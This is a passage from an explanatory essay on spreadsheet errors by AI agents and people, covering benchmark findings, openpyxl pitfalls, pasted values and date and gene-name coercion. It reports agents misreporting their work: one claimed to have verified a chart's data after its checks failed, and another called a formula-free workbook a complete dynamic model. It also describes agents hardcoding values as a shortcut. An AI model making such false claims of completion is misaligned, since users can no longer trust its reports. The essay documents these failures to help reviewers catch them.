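Some of these causes overlap. Comparing a profit figure that includes other income with a budget figure that excludes it counts as poor judgement here, but it would be a misreading if the instructions had defined the two figures. The 2% for missing sense checks also seems to understate how often a sense check would have helped. For example, comparing the doubled salaries with last year's payroll would have caught that error too. Agents often add their own checks, but these mostly compare one part of the model with another.

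The causes differ a lot between stronger and weaker agents. Poeltl and colleagues call the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models "frontier" agents. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of their failures, while implementation and delivery caused 13%. For the eight agents that used Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen, the figures were 52% and 47%. These are shares of each group's failures, and the frontier agents failed fewer tasks overall. The researchers report that the frontier agents made far fewer implementation and delivery errors, but no fewer errors of reading or judgement.

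### Which of these errors a reader would notice

A manager who opens a workbook with blank answer cells will notice them at once, but other delivery failures are easier to miss. Some of the agents' formulas showed #NAME? only after recalculation, so the error might not appear in a program that displays cached values. At least some readers would also notice the customer share that grew past 100%.

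The other three causes usually leave a complete workbook with plausible numbers, and together they account for 83% of the failed attempts. Not all of these errors are silent. A wage bill twice the normal size will probably stand out to whoever runs the payroll, although a new investor may have nothing to compare it with. Blank cells and broken formulas are much more common among the weaker agents' failures, so a reader who relies on a quick look for untidiness will catch fewer of the stronger agents' errors.

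Misreadings are also hard to find by studying the workbook alone. If the instructions ask for a cash-flow movement and the agent reports a balance, every formula can be correct for a balance, so the reviewer has to compare the workbook with the instructions. Panko gives the same advice for human errors, because many begin before the builder types anything into the sheet.

Comparing Panko's results with those of Poeltl and colleagues gives at best suggestive evidence that agents make more planning mistakes and fewer slips than people do. Mechanical errors were 41% of the total for Panko's 82 builders, while implementation and delivery together caused only 13% of the frontier agents' failures. But Panko counted individual errors on one task, and Poeltl and colleagues counted failed attempts on 101 tasks, so an attempt with one misreading and five slips would appear only once in their count.

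### Errors in a half-finished workbook

In an existing workbook, an agent also has to work out how somebody else built the model. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 321 tasks. To create them, finance professionals built complete workbooks from company filings and other business data, then removed parts, planted errors or wrote requests for charts. The workbooks have an average of about 12 sheets, and the agent has to change an average of about 594 cells.

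The researchers used two scores for most tasks. One is the share of target cells that end up with the right value. The other is the share of workbooks in which every cell is right, including the cells the agent should have left alone. On the 100 financial-modelling tasks, which average 1,165 target cells each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.69% of target cells right but only 34% of workbooks.

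If each cell had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, practically no workbook with 1,165 target cells would be completely right. Since 34 out of 100 were, the errors must cluster in some workbooks. The 34 perfect workbooks contribute 34 points to the average of 89.69%, so the other 66 must average about 84%. A typical failed workbook is therefore mostly right, and a reader who checks a few cells at random could easily find nothing wrong.

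Zhu and colleagues read a sample of Opus 4.6's failed attempts and defined six classes of failure:

- **Task misunderstanding:** the agent pursues the wrong goal.
- **Insufficient inspection:** it starts editing before it has looked at enough of the workbook.
- **Wrong target selection:** it knows what to do but does it in the wrong cells or sheets.
- **Turn limit exceeded:** it runs out of steps.
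- **Format or output error:** it has the right values but gives them the wrong format or fails to produce a valid file.
- **Other:** anything else.

Claude Code, an AI coding tool, then sorted the failures. The most common were insufficient inspection and choosing the wrong target. In MBABench-2.0, the most common was misreading the instructions. This difference may be mostly due to the tasks, since an agent that completes somebody else's model has thousands of existing formulas to inspect, while one that builds a model from scratch has few.

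In a financial model of Procter & Gamble, Opus 4.6 had to calculate the ratio of debt to equity. It copied the sum of long-term and short-term borrowings from a neighbouring ratio, but the reference workbook counted only long-term borrowings as debt. One cell showed 0.4591 instead of 0.2265, though 88% of the target cells were right. Analysts define this ratio in both ways, so in another workbook it might be a disputed choice. Zhu and colleagues treat it as an error because the agent didn't check the definitions used elsewhere in the model. They classed it as wrong target selection, although insufficient inspection seems to fit at least as well.

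In a banking model, the agent wrote formulas from general financial knowledge, such as total equity divided by the number of shares. The definitions were correct, but the formulas referred to the wrong rows, and only 3 of 73 target cells were right. The agent also filled cells that had to stay empty for other formulas to work, which caused a visible #VALUE! error. Zhu and colleagues put this failure in two classes, insufficient inspection and wrong target selection, although they had designed the classes to be mutually exclusive.

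Agents can also misreport their own checks. In one charting task, Opus 4.6 tried three times to confirm that its chart contained all the data, and each check failed. It then claimed to have confirmed from the file that all four data series were present. The chart met only 3 of the 23 criteria, and its columns overlapped instead of standing side by side.

These results predate several newer models. The online leaderboard for Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *SpreadsheetBench* lists only the eight models originally tested, all dated March 2026. MBABench-2.0 includes newer models but uses different tasks, so its results don't show how much higher those models would score on *SpreadsheetBench*.

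### The leases that weren't in the answer

Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is no wrong cell to look at. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests for them by asking agents questions about 70 workbooks and data files. More than half of the tasks require the agent to list every item that meets some condition and nothing else.

One task was to list every tenancy in a workbook of rented properties that had either a discount about to end or a break clause (a right to end the lease early) that someone could still use. Nine qualified. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six whose discounts were ending and left out the three that qualified only because the tenant could leave. Those three were on a separate sheet, BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of them. All six tenancies in the answer belonged there, so a property manager who checked them one by one would have found nothing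 wrong.

GPT-6 Astra made a similar error with a medical data dictionary, listing only three of the eight codes for patients who can't leave home. In a third workbook, it recommended two products when only one was cleared, and wrote that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, although another sheet did. That false statement is arguably worse than leaving the information out, because it discourages the reader from looking for it.

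The missing leases could go into several of the classes above. Panko and Halverson would call them an omission. Poeltl and colleagues might call them a misreading, since the agent seems to have ignored half of the request, and Zhu and colleagues might call them insufficient inspection. Omission is probably the most useful label for somebody checking the answer, because it suggests counting the qualifying leases in the source and comparing that number with the number in the answer.

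The best model in this test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of its attempts, and the median across the 20 configurations was 19.3%. Newer models did better; Argon, for example, scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures cover every kind of failure, and Garre and colleagues describe only four failed attempts in detail, so we can't tell how common omissions were. The researchers also graded only the agents' written answers, not files.

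### Why these scores can't be compared with human error rates

Two comparisons between agents and people point in opposite directions, and neither is sound. Opus 4.6 got about 10% of its target cells wrong on the financial-modelling tasks, while people in most laboratory experiments got 1% to 6% of their cells wrong, which makes the agent look worse. The best agent in MBABench-2.0 got the numbers wrong in 41% of the Medium and harder tasks, while people got 51% of their small laboratory workbooks wrong, which makes the agent look better, especially since its spreadsheets were much larger.

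The main problem is that the studies count errors differently. Panko and Halverson counted an error once, in the cell where it occurred, even if the builder copied it or other cells depended on it. The target-cell score counts every cell with a wrong value. The sales workbook has fourteen formula cells but only three distinct formulas. If an agent forgets the 5% discount in the revenue formula, all fourteen values are wrong and its score is 0%. If it gets revenue right but writes =SUM(D2:D12), which misses a row, only the total and the Summary figure are wrong, and its score is 86%. Panko and Halverson's method would count one error in three distinct formulas in both cases.

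The target-cell score can also be too high. It compares values, so a correct total typed over a formula counts as right. The broad count in the audit by Powell and colleagues would have included that as an error.

Scoring whole tasks creates a different problem because one wrong answer fails the task, so small risks add up across answers as they do across the formulas in a workbook. If a modeller had an independent 99% chance of getting each of the 130 answers in DayMonthYear right, they would get them all right only about 27% of the time.

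The tasks also differ in difficulty by design. Panko's wall problem was easy, whereas Zhu and colleagues included only tasks that needed financial knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Each GDP.xlsx task started from a piece of work on which AI models had already failed the person who wrote the task, so the failure rates in GDP.xlsx will be higher than those for ordinary office work.

None of the three benchmarks reports how well people do on the same tasks. Poeltl and colleagues decided against measuring this because the result would depend on the modellers' experience, how long they had and whether anybody reviewed their work. These difficulties apply just as much to the laboratory experiments, which still produced useful numbers once the researchers described who took part and under what conditions.

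Zhu and colleagues had two finance professionals try each task without seeing the solution. The reviewers accepted 225 of the 321 tasks in the first round, and Zhu's team had to repair the other 96. But the reviewers were looking for unclear instructions and faulty files, so the 96 repairs don't measure how often people got the answer wrong. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same instructions and count the distinct errors in both sets of workbooks.

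## Pasted values, broken references and lost formulas

In a working spreadsheet, the results update when the inputs change. A workbook can stop doing this in several ways, and every figure may still be right when it happens.

Suppose an agent has typed 12000 into D14 of the sales workbook in place of =SUM(D2:D13), and the company then raises its price from $10 to $11. When somebody updates all twelve price cells, each month's revenue rises to $1,100, so the year's total should be $13,200, but D14 stays at 12,000. The Summary sheet also shows 12,000, because its link to D14 works. Somebody on the Sales sheet could find the mistake by adding up column D, but the managers, who read only the Summary sheet, would plan around a figure that is $1,200 too low.

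The mistake would be harder to find if the agent had typed in the twelve monthly revenues as numbers and kept the sum as a formula. The total would then match the column, but both would be out of date.

### Numbers calculated outside the workbook

Many agents edit Excel files with openpyxl, a free Python library. It can write a formula into a cell, but it "never evaluates formula", according to *Simple Formualae*, a page of its manual. An agent that writes =SUM(D2:D13) therefore can't get the result until another program calculates it. If the agent adds up the revenues in Python instead, it gets the total of 12,000 immediately, and the easiest next step is to write that number into the cell. *Skill Transfer* (2026), a paper on adapting agents' instructions for weaker models, gives an example of this mistake in which a program averages some values and writes the result, 42.5, into cell D20,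 where it stays the same when the values change.

In *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, Sigurðarson (2026) blames these errors on the lack of a program that can run formulas. Without one, he argues, the agent has to turn a spreadsheet problem into a programming problem. His company, GRID, sells such a program.

The best evidence on which agents paste values only partly supports him. For *MBABench*, the forerunner of MBABench-2.0, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) gave more than 18 agents modelling tasks from competitions and a finance training course, then inspected the workbooks. The agents that tended to hardcode values were ChatGPT Pro and the Claude and ChatGPT add-ins for Excel. The pasted values were "typically correct", so the agents could evidently do the calculations somewhere. In an extreme case, the Claude add-in typed an entire model. Its cell for 2019 revenue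 held 4957.2 instead of a formula multiplying the number of orders by the price. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version filled the output columns with correct numbers and no formulas. GPT-5.4, running in the researchers' own harness, typed values into 24.7% of the cells on its answer sheets.

Agents sometimes paste numbers even when they can calculate formulas. Being able to run a formula lets an agent check its work, but the agent still has to choose to write one. The add-ins work inside Excel, but they pasted numbers too, especially on the harder tasks, which suggests that they take the shortcut when the formulas get difficult. Claude's web version, which used openpyxl and recalculated with the free office suite LibreOffice, produced better workbooks than either add-in. GPT-5.4 also hardcoded numbers in the researchers' harness, which recalculated after every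 formula.

Occasionally the tools leave an agent little choice. In many financial models, interest depends on debt, debt depends on cash, and cash depends on interest. Excel can solve such a loop by repeating the calculation until the numbers settle, but Claude's web version had no tool that could. On one task, 1,044 of its 1,782 formulas returned #VALUE!. The agent then began rebuilding the model, doing the calculations in Python, but its session ended before it finished.

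A cell can also contain a formula that doesn't update when the data changes. Ian Schnoor, who runs the Financial Modeling Institute, recalls in ICAEW's *AI in Excel* (2026) that he once asked an agent for a formula to deal with 1,000 rows of data. It wrote 1,000 different formulas in one column, all with hardcoded values. In the sales workbook, that would mean =100*10 in D2 and, if March had 150 units, =150*10 in D4. The results would be right, but they wouldn't change if someone edited the units or the price. A reviewer who could normally read one formula and confirm that the rest are copies would have to read all 1,000. This is one person's recollection of an agent he doesn't name, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

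### Saving old results over the formulas

An agent can also destroy someone else's formulas without typing over them. When a program opens a workbook with openpyxl, it gets the formula from each formula cell by default. If the data_only setting is on, it instead gets the value stored "the last time Excel read the sheet", according to openpyxl's documentation. It has to read the file twice to get both.

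Suppose a user asks an agent to raise March's sales to 150 units. To read the numbers, the agent opens the workbook with data_only switched on, which loads the stored result of each formula instead of the formula itself. It writes 150 into B4 and saves the file. The save replaces all fourteen formulas with their old results, including the one on the Summary sheet, which didn't need editing. March now shows 150 units at $10 but revenue of $1,000, and the annual total is still $12,000 instead of $12,500.

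Anthropic warns in its instructions for agents that work on spreadsheets that this loss is permanent, and tells the agent to open the file twice, once for the formulas and once for the values. Smithery, a website that lists such instructions, has a copy.

The loss is silent only if the file has cached values to save. openpyxl stores none when it writes a formula, so a workbook that it saved last has no cached values for those cells until another program recalculates it. In *Formulas are becoming blank*, Isabaev described editing a workbook with openpyxl, reopening it with data_only switched on and saving it again. The formula cells came out empty, which anybody would notice. A workbook that a person built and saved in Excel has a full set of cached values, so it is more likely to lose its formulas silently.

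The usual remedy is to pass the file through a program that calculates the formulas. Charlie Clark, who maintains openpyxl, gave this advice when Verma (2017) asked why his results had vanished. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes an agent that does this automatically. After each edit, a server recalculates the workbook in LibreOffice and reads the values back, and a second model compares them with the task. If something looks wrong, the first model corrects it and the second checks again.

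Recalculation can also damage a file if LibreOffice saves it. A later post on GRID's blog gives the example of an Excel data table, a grid that shows how a result, such as a share price, varies with two assumptions. LibreOffice writes the table back as a formula that Excel doesn't have. Excel then reports a problem with the file and offers a repair that turns every cell of the table into a fixed number. A colleague who receives the repaired file sees no warning. GRID competes with LibreOffice here, so it has a reason to look for such cases. According to the same post, Anthropic has since changed its instructions so that LibreOffice works on a copy and only the values go back into the original.

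A recalculation without errors also doesn't show that the formulas are right. For example, according to the Smithery copy, if an agent uses openpyxl to write a function that returns a whole list, such as FILTER, newer versions of LibreOffice may fill in only the first cell, and the check still reports zero errors.

### References that don't follow

Excel updates the affected formulas when someone inserts a row, but openpyxl moves the cells without changing any formulas. openpyxl's *Inserting and deleting rows and columns, moving ranges of cells* explains that managing formula dependencies is outside the library's scope, so whoever writes the code has to update them.

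Suppose the company sells an extra 50 units at a trade fair, and an agent inserts a row for the sale above June, at row 7. Revenue for the year should rise to $12,500. With openpyxl, this happens instead:

1. The trade fair's revenue, in D7, is correct at $500.
2. June moves down to row 8, but its formula is still =B7*C7, so it also shows $500.
3. Every later month now uses the units and price of the month before. The revenues look right because those months all had the same sales.
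4. The total moves to D15 but still adds up D2 to D13. It leaves out December and comes to 11,000.
5. The Summary sheet still points to D14, which now holds December's revenue, so it gives annual revenue as 1,000.

A manager would surely question the 1,000. But if the agent notices it and corrects only that link, both sheets will show 11,000 and appear correct.

In *How can I insert rows in Excel using openpyxl*, Shukla (2025) asked for help inserting rows in a sheet full of linked formulas. Clark replied that Shukla would have to build his own map of which formulas depend on which. Some agent developers have written tools for this. Nous Research's tool shifts the references, but it can't shift images, charts or the formulas inside conditional formatting rules. It lists whatever it couldn't shift, which helps if the agent reads the list.

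Excel too can leave a new row out of a total when the row is at the edge of the range. A SUM adjusts to a new row only if the row falls inside its range, according to Microsoft's *SUM function*. A row inserted between December and the total falls outside D2:D13. NYU's *USING THE SUM FUNCTION*, a course handout, describes this as one of the most common problems since the first spreadsheet program. Excel only sometimes extends the range automatically. In *Inserting Rows Outside of Sum Range Changes the Rows Summed*, TChern745 (2024) reported that the total in column C had picked up the new rows while identical totals in columns D to R had not. Putting the data in an Excel table avoids the problem, because a formula can then refer to the whole column by name, and new rows join it automatically.

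Missing dollar signs can cause errors long after an agent writes the formulas. If the price is in cell F1, an agent that writes each month's formula from a program can put F1 in all of them without dollar signs, and every result will be correct. The error appears only when a user adds a month by copying the last formula down, as people normally do. Yen and colleagues point out that a reference without dollar signs does no harm in a formula that nobody will copy.

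Deleting the Sales sheet would turn the Summary figure into a visible #REF!, but an IFERROR wrapper can hide that error, just as one hid the missing December price. Suppose the Summary sheet adds the revenue of two regions, $12,000 each, and the agent has wrapped each link so that an error counts as 0. If somebody then deletes one region's sheet, the total falls from $24,000 to $12,000 without showing an error.

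A wrapper that returns a message is safer than one that returns 0. In the tests by Yen and colleagues, ChatGPT Pro often wrote wrappers that return messages such as "ERR: Missing destination". But SUM ignores text. If December's revenue cell contains an error message, the total is 11,000, and someone who reads only the Summary sheet never sees the message.

### Is a correct pasted number an error?

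The 12000 typed into D14 was correct when the agent typed it, so it may seem harsh to call it an error. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Somebody will change the workbook's inputs.
2. When they do, the cell labelled "Total" should show the total of the new inputs.
3. A typed number won't change.
4. A cell that will go wrong in ordinary use, without a warning, is already faulty.

The third premise is true, and the first is true of most financial models. Yen and colleagues note that an analyst's model goes to managers and then to clients, who routinely try out different assumptions.

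The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. If the fixed value in D14 is merely poor practice, as Powell and colleagues usually judged constants inside formulas to be, the error happens only when somebody changes the price and doesn't check the total. But input cells are meant to be changed, so that person has done nothing wrong. D14 also fails to match its label from the start, because "Total" describes a calculation and the cell doesn't contain one.

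A formula can also be wrong when its result is correct. In one task set by Yen and colleagues, Claude's web version wrote a formula that added up the wrong four quarters, but the quarters were so similar that it gave the expected answer.

The argument doesn't apply to every typed number. If a manager only wants to know last year's revenue and will never use the file again, the first premise is false and a typed 12,000 is fine. The instructions in *Skill Transfer* allow typed values if the user explicitly asks for fixed final values, but not merely because Python is easier. This seems sensible, because a user who asks for a workbook without mentioning formulas probably expects them. Even if nobody changes anything, formulas let a reader see how a number was calculated, which hardly matters for a sum of twelve figures but matters a lot for a simulation with a thousand rows.

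The second premise is false for a figure that is frozen deliberately. If the label is "2025 revenue, as published", the number should stay at 12,000 even if somebody later finds that March's sales were higher, because the company published 12,000. A formula would be an error here because it would replace the published figure with a recalculated one. The label has to make clear that the figure is frozen, and should preferably give its source.

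Somebody has to type an assumption, such as the $10 price, because no formula calculates it. Ideally they type it once, in a labelled cell that every formula uses. In the sales workbook, the price is typed in twelve cells, so somebody who updates only eleven of them will create a new error. A typed growth rate of 5% is fine if it is the sales director's guess, but it should be a formula if its label is "average growth over the last three years".

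### Finding the cells that should move

The most direct test is to work out what the result should be after changing one input, make that change in a copy of the workbook, and compare. The table below applies this test to the sales workbook, with the original inputs restored before each change. The last column gives the number of formulas in the file.

| Version of the workbook | Summary figure with the price at $11 | Summary figure with March at 150 units | Formulas |
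|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13,200 | 12,500 | 14 |
| Total typed as 12000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 13 |
| Twelve monthly revenues typed | 12,000 | 12,000 | 2 |
| Price typed into the formulas, as in =B2*10 | 12,000 | 12,500 | 14 |
| Both numbers typed, as in =100*10 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 14 |
| Sum stops at D12 | 12,100 | 11,500 | 14 |
| Every formula saved as a value | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 |

Changing one input isn't enough, because the version with =B2*10 responds correctly when March's units change and fails only when the price changes. Yen and colleagues found this error in a model built by the Claude add-in, which had typed 0.26, the ratio of overheads to revenue, into a formula. Somebody who tested only the revenue would have seen overheads change as expected.

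A figure that changes when its inputs change can still be wrong. When the sum stops at D12, the Summary figure rises after both changes, and after the second it rises by exactly the right amount, $500. To find the error, the tester has to compare the new total with the expected one, or change December's value and see that the total stays the same.

Dates need the same test. Yen and colleagues describe a model in which the agent had typed the year and month headings as fixed values, so they would not have changed if someone had changed the start date. In MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues require a single labelled date that drives all the periods, so a tester can change that cell and see whether the whole timeline updates.

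Sometimes a cell should stay the same when an input changes. In another example from Yen and colleagues, a lender adds 2% to the interest rate if a company's debt is more than four times its earnings. With debt of $10 million and earnings of $2.2 million, the ratio is 4.55. Raising the debt to $10.5 million takes the ratio to 4.77, so the 2% correctly stays the same. A larger change to the input usually shows whether the cell responds to it. It also keeps rounding from hiding a small change in the result. If nothing in the workbook changes, Excel may be in manual calculation mode.

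A script can count a workbook's formulas in a few seconds. This is the best test for the data_only accident, which reduces the count to zero. It also reveals when an agent hasn't done the work. In one of the hardest tasks in the first MBABench study, the expert solution had 20,925 formulas. xAI's Grok 4.20 wrote none but reported a "complete dynamic 30-year integrated model".

A low formula count doesn't prove that an agent pasted values. For a mortgage task, the expert solution had 8,006 formulas because it calculated every month separately. The agents' solutions had only 49 to 305 because they used Excel's loan-payment function, which is legitimate as long as the interest rate doesn't vary.

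The total number of formulas can also stay the same when some are lost, for example if an agent adds ten formulas and pastes values over ten others. If an earlier version of the file exists, a better check is to list the cells that used to hold a formula and now hold a plain number. This would have caught the error in Wu and Wu's study where an agent replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. It would miss a cell changed to =100*10, which is still a formula, but software that compares neighbouring formulas can catch that.

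Excel's Trace Precedents command draws arrows to a formula from the cells it uses, so a reviewer can work back from the Summary figure to find the exact cell at fault. In the correct workbook, the trail runs from the Summary sheet to D14, then to the twelve revenues, and ends at the units and prices. If the total was typed in, the trail ends at D14. If a revenue is calculated as =B2*10, the trail reaches the units but not the price. Tracing every figure in a large model would take far too long, but a reviewer can trace the few that the decision depends on.

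## Dates, numbers and identifiers that change on the way in

Tracing a total back to its inputs doesn't help if the inputs changed when somebody loaded them. A product code can be 00123 in a supplier's file and 123 in the workbook, and every formula that uses it will still work. This change is an example of type coercion, in which a program converts an entry into another kind of data, such as text into a number or a date.

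Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* lists four conversions that Excel makes by default when somebody types or pastes data, or opens a CSV file (a plain text file with commas between the values):

| Entry | What Excel stores | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 00123 | 123 | Numbers have no leading zeros |
| 12345678901234567890 | 12345678901234500000 | Excel keeps only 15 significant digits |
| 123E5 | 12,300,000 | Excel reads "E5" as "times ten to the fifth" |
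| JAN1 | 1 January | It looks like a date |

Excel converts typed digits to numbers, which is usually what people want because they can add them up. This can cause errors when the digits are an identifier, such as a product code or an account number. If ten orders have 16-digit numbers that differ only in the last digit, Excel changes that digit to 0 in all ten, and a report that groups sales by order number will show them as one large order. Changing the cells to text afterwards doesn't restore the original digits.

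### How Excel stores a date

Excel stores a date as a serial number that counts days from the start of 1900, and the cell's format displays that number as a date. The serial number for 1 January 1900 is 1, and for 5 July 2011 it is 40729. Times are fractions of a day, so noon is 0.5.

Excel uses the computer's regional settings to determine which part of 03/04/2026 is the month, so it stores the same entry as 4 March (serial number 46085) on an American computer and 3 April (46115) on a British one. Two-digit years can also be misread. According to Microsoft's *Change the date system, format, or two-digit year interpretation*, Excel by default takes 00 to 29 as the 2000s and 30 to 99 as the 1900s, so =YEAR("1/1/31") gives 1931. A bond due in 2031 would appear to have matured in 1931 if its date were entered with a two-digit year.

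Excel also has a second date system, which starts in 1904 and was the default in older Mac versions. Microsoft's *Differences between the 1900 and the 1904 date system in Excel* gives the example of 5 July 1998, which becomes 6 July 2002 when copied from a workbook that uses the 1900 system into one that uses the 1904 system. The date shifts by 1,462 days, although the two systems' starting dates are only 1,460 days apart. One extra day arises because the first day is numbered 1 in the 1900 system and 0 in the 1904 system. The other arises because Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year and counts a 29 February that didn't exist.

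If every date in a workbook moves by 1,462 days, the number of days between any two dates stays the same, so the interest on a loan could be right even when all its payment dates are wrong. Adding or subtracting 1,462 corrects the dates, but it's easy to pick the wrong one. Even Microsoft's page on two-digit years swaps the two serial numbers for 5 July 2007.

Programs that read the serial numbers can also count from the wrong date. On Microsoft's forum, a user called Craig described passing 43375, which is 2 October 2018, to a database that added it to 1 January 1900. He reported that the result was one day out. It should have been two days out, because his script didn't account for the false leap day or for Excel numbering 1 January 1900 as day 1. He fixed the error by sending the date as text, 2018-10-02.

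### A column with two kinds of date

Suppose a company's London office writes the day first and its New York office writes the month first. Somebody combines their orders in one CSV file and opens it in Excel on an American computer:

| Order | Office | Date in the file | Date meant | Date in Excel | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London | 03/03/2026 | 3 March | 3 March | $100 |
| 2 | London | 05/03/2026 | 5 March | 3 May | $200 |
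| 3 | London | 03/04/2026 | 3 April | 4 March | $300 |
| 4 | London | 17/03/2026 | 17 March | Text | $400 |
| 5 | New York | 03/05/2026 | 5 March | 5 March | $500 |
| 6 | New York | 03/20/2026 | 20 March | 20 March | $600 |
| 7 | New York | 04/02/2026 | 2 April | 2 April | $700 |

Excel gets the dates of orders 2 and 3 wrong. It leaves the date of order 4 as text because there is no seventeenth month. The date of order 1 is right only because the day and month are the same number.

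March's orders should add up to $1,800. A formula that adds the amounts dated from 1 to 31 March gives $1,500, because it leaves out orders 2 and 4 and wrongly includes order 3. April's total comes to $700 instead of $1,000. Excel shows no error, and $1,500 is a plausible figure for March. British settings would correct the dates of the London orders but misread New York's, and March would come to $700.

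If a year of daily dates has the day and month in the opposite order from the one Excel expects, 221 of the 365 will stay as text because their day is above 12. Another 132 will become the wrong date, and 12 will be right because the day and month are the same number. Somebody will probably notice that many text entries, since Excel normally aligns text left and dates right. But if a file covers only the first twelve days of a month, every date will convert and nothing in the column will look odd.

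### Numbers that a sum skips or misreads

A number stored as text looks like any other number, but SUM skips it. Suppose a sales workbook lists 100 units a month at $10 each, and December's 100 is stored as text. The revenue formula =B13*C13 still gives $1,000, because Excel converts text to a number when it multiplies. But =SUM(B2:B13) gives 1,100 units instead of 1,200. Dividing the year's correct revenue by 1,100 then gives an average price of $10.91 instead of $10.

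Desktop Excel marks these cells with a green triangle. MBABench-2.0 (Poeltl et al.) requires agents to resolve such warnings even when the figure is correct. If a warning is a false alarm, such as one for a year deliberately stored as text, the agent can instead dismiss or explain it.

Numbers can change size when a file that uses decimal commas is opened with settings that expect decimal points. In Germany, 1.500 means fifteen hundred and 1,459 means slightly less than one and a half. With American settings, Excel reads the first as one and a half and the second as more than fourteen hundred. If a German file lists sales of 800, 950 and 1.500 units, the total will be 1,751.5 instead of 3,250. Someone might notice the half unit, unless the cell's format hides decimals.

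Percentages cause a similar problem because people write 5% as both 5 and 0.05. If a forecast formula is written for 0.05 and the input is 5, revenue grows from $12,000 to $72,000, which is hard to miss. If the formula divides by 100 and the input is 0.05, the forecast is $12,006, which looks like a forecast of flat revenue. A person who types 5 into a cell with a percentage format gets 5%, but a program that writes the number 5 into the same cell produces 500%.

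### Genes that became dates

The best evidence on how often automatic conversion goes unnoticed comes from genetics. Excel turns the gene name SEPT2 into 2-Sep and MARCH1 into 1-Mar, a problem researchers had described by 2004. For *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta screened 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted name. The affected files had about 24 converted names each, sometimes in the first few rows, where anyone who opened the file could have seen them.

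Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, repeated the exercise with open-access papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 with gene lists (30.9%). They covered many more journals than the earlier study and their program also looked for five-digit numbers, so the higher rate doesn't show that the problem got worse. Within their sample, the rate stayed between 28% and 33% every year, so the publicity after 2016 doesn't seem to have helped.

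The five-digit numbers are serial numbers. If somebody notices that SEPT2 has become 2 September 2016 and changes the cell's format to text, the cell shows 42615. This kind of error accounted for about 16% of the affected files that Abeysooriya and colleagues examined for error type.

The computer's language also affects which gene names are converted. The study found AGO2 converted to August, probably by Excel in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and MEI1 converted to May, which is "mei" in Dutch. A scientist who tests a file on an English computer wouldn't see either error.

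Some of the original names can't be recovered. Ziemann and colleagues found 166 files with no other information that could identify the genes. *Gene Updater*, a tool for repairing the names, can't restore Mar-01 without such information, because both MARC1 and MARCH1 can turn into it. Other researchers reuse the files, so these errors can matter even if, as some scientists argue, they rarely affect the original paper's conclusions.

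In 2020, the committee that names human genes began renaming genes whose names were most at risk of being converted to dates, so MARCH1 became MARCHF1 and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. Old names and gene names in other species remained a problem. In a small sample from June 2022, *Gene Updater* still found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names.

In October 2023, Microsoft let users switch off the four conversions, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess up*. They are still on by default. Fifadra explains in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that Excel can also warn users before it converts a CSV file, but that the conversions can't be switched off while a macro is running. Even with date conversion off, Excel may treat JAN-1 as a date. The setting stores entries as text, so a user who protects product codes this way may also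 end up with quantities that SUM skips.

### The missing COVID-19 cases

Spreadsheet imports can also lose data without converting anything. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* reported that the agency's daily figures had left out 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October 2020. According to the Guardian, quoted in FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16,000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020), a laboratory sent its results as a CSV file, which can be any length, and somebody loaded it into Excel, which cut off the rows past its limit. That limit is 1,048,576 rows per sheet, or 65,536 in the older format that the agency may have been using.

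People who tested positive still got their results in the usual way, according to Computer Weekly's *Technical glitch causes nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases to go unreported*. But the daily count was too low, and a lower number of cases is plausible during an epidemic.

The missing cases were lost to truncation, not coercion. The surviving rows were correct, and no entry became a different kind of data. Coercion usually changes what is in the rows without changing how many there are, so counting rows would have caught the missing cases but none of the converted genes. Cutting an account number to 15 digits is coercion, because Excel does it only after converting the account number to a number. If the cell holds text, all the digits survive.

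### Where agents add conversions

An agent may move the same data through several programs, and each can convert it. The first conversion often happens when the agent reads the workbook. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) converts workbooks to comma-separated text before giving them to the model, because people mostly use models this way to extract data from spreadsheets. In this format, the number 100 and the text "100" look the same, so the model can't identify which cells SUM will skip.

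Many agents then use pandas, a Python library for working with tables, which guesses the type of each column in a CSV file. By default, it reads 00123 as 123, as Excel does. It also treats "NA" as a missing value, so if a company uses that code for North America, the region's sales can disappear from a report by region. As *Pandas for Reproducible Data Analysis* (2026) explains, a column containing currency signs or commas becomes text. If an agent adds up "100" and "200" as text, it gets "100200".

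Dates are harder. Given the seven orders above, recent versions of pandas infer the date format from the first row, assume that the month comes first, and stop with an error at 17/03/2026. The error alerts the agent to the problem, but the agent can easily suppress it without fixing the dates. If it sets pandas to treat unreadable dates as missing, the March total is $1,500, as in Excel. If it sets pandas to interpret each date separately, order 4 is correctly read as 17 March, but orders 2 and 3 are still wrong and the March total is $1,900. The second result is arguably worse because it has no missing dates for a reviewer to notice.

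An agent that writes its results with openpyxl can store numbers and dates as text. Excel converts 1000 to a number when a person types it, but openpyxl keeps the string "1000" as text, and does the same with a date written as a string. If the agent delivers a CSV file instead, Excel converts the values when the user opens it, after the agent has finished. The agent's code may run on a server with American settings while the user is in London, so Excel could misread the dates even if the agent checked every one.

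### How well agents handle dates and types

No test that isolates date order turned up among those published in 2025 and 2026. The nearest measurements combine it with other problems.

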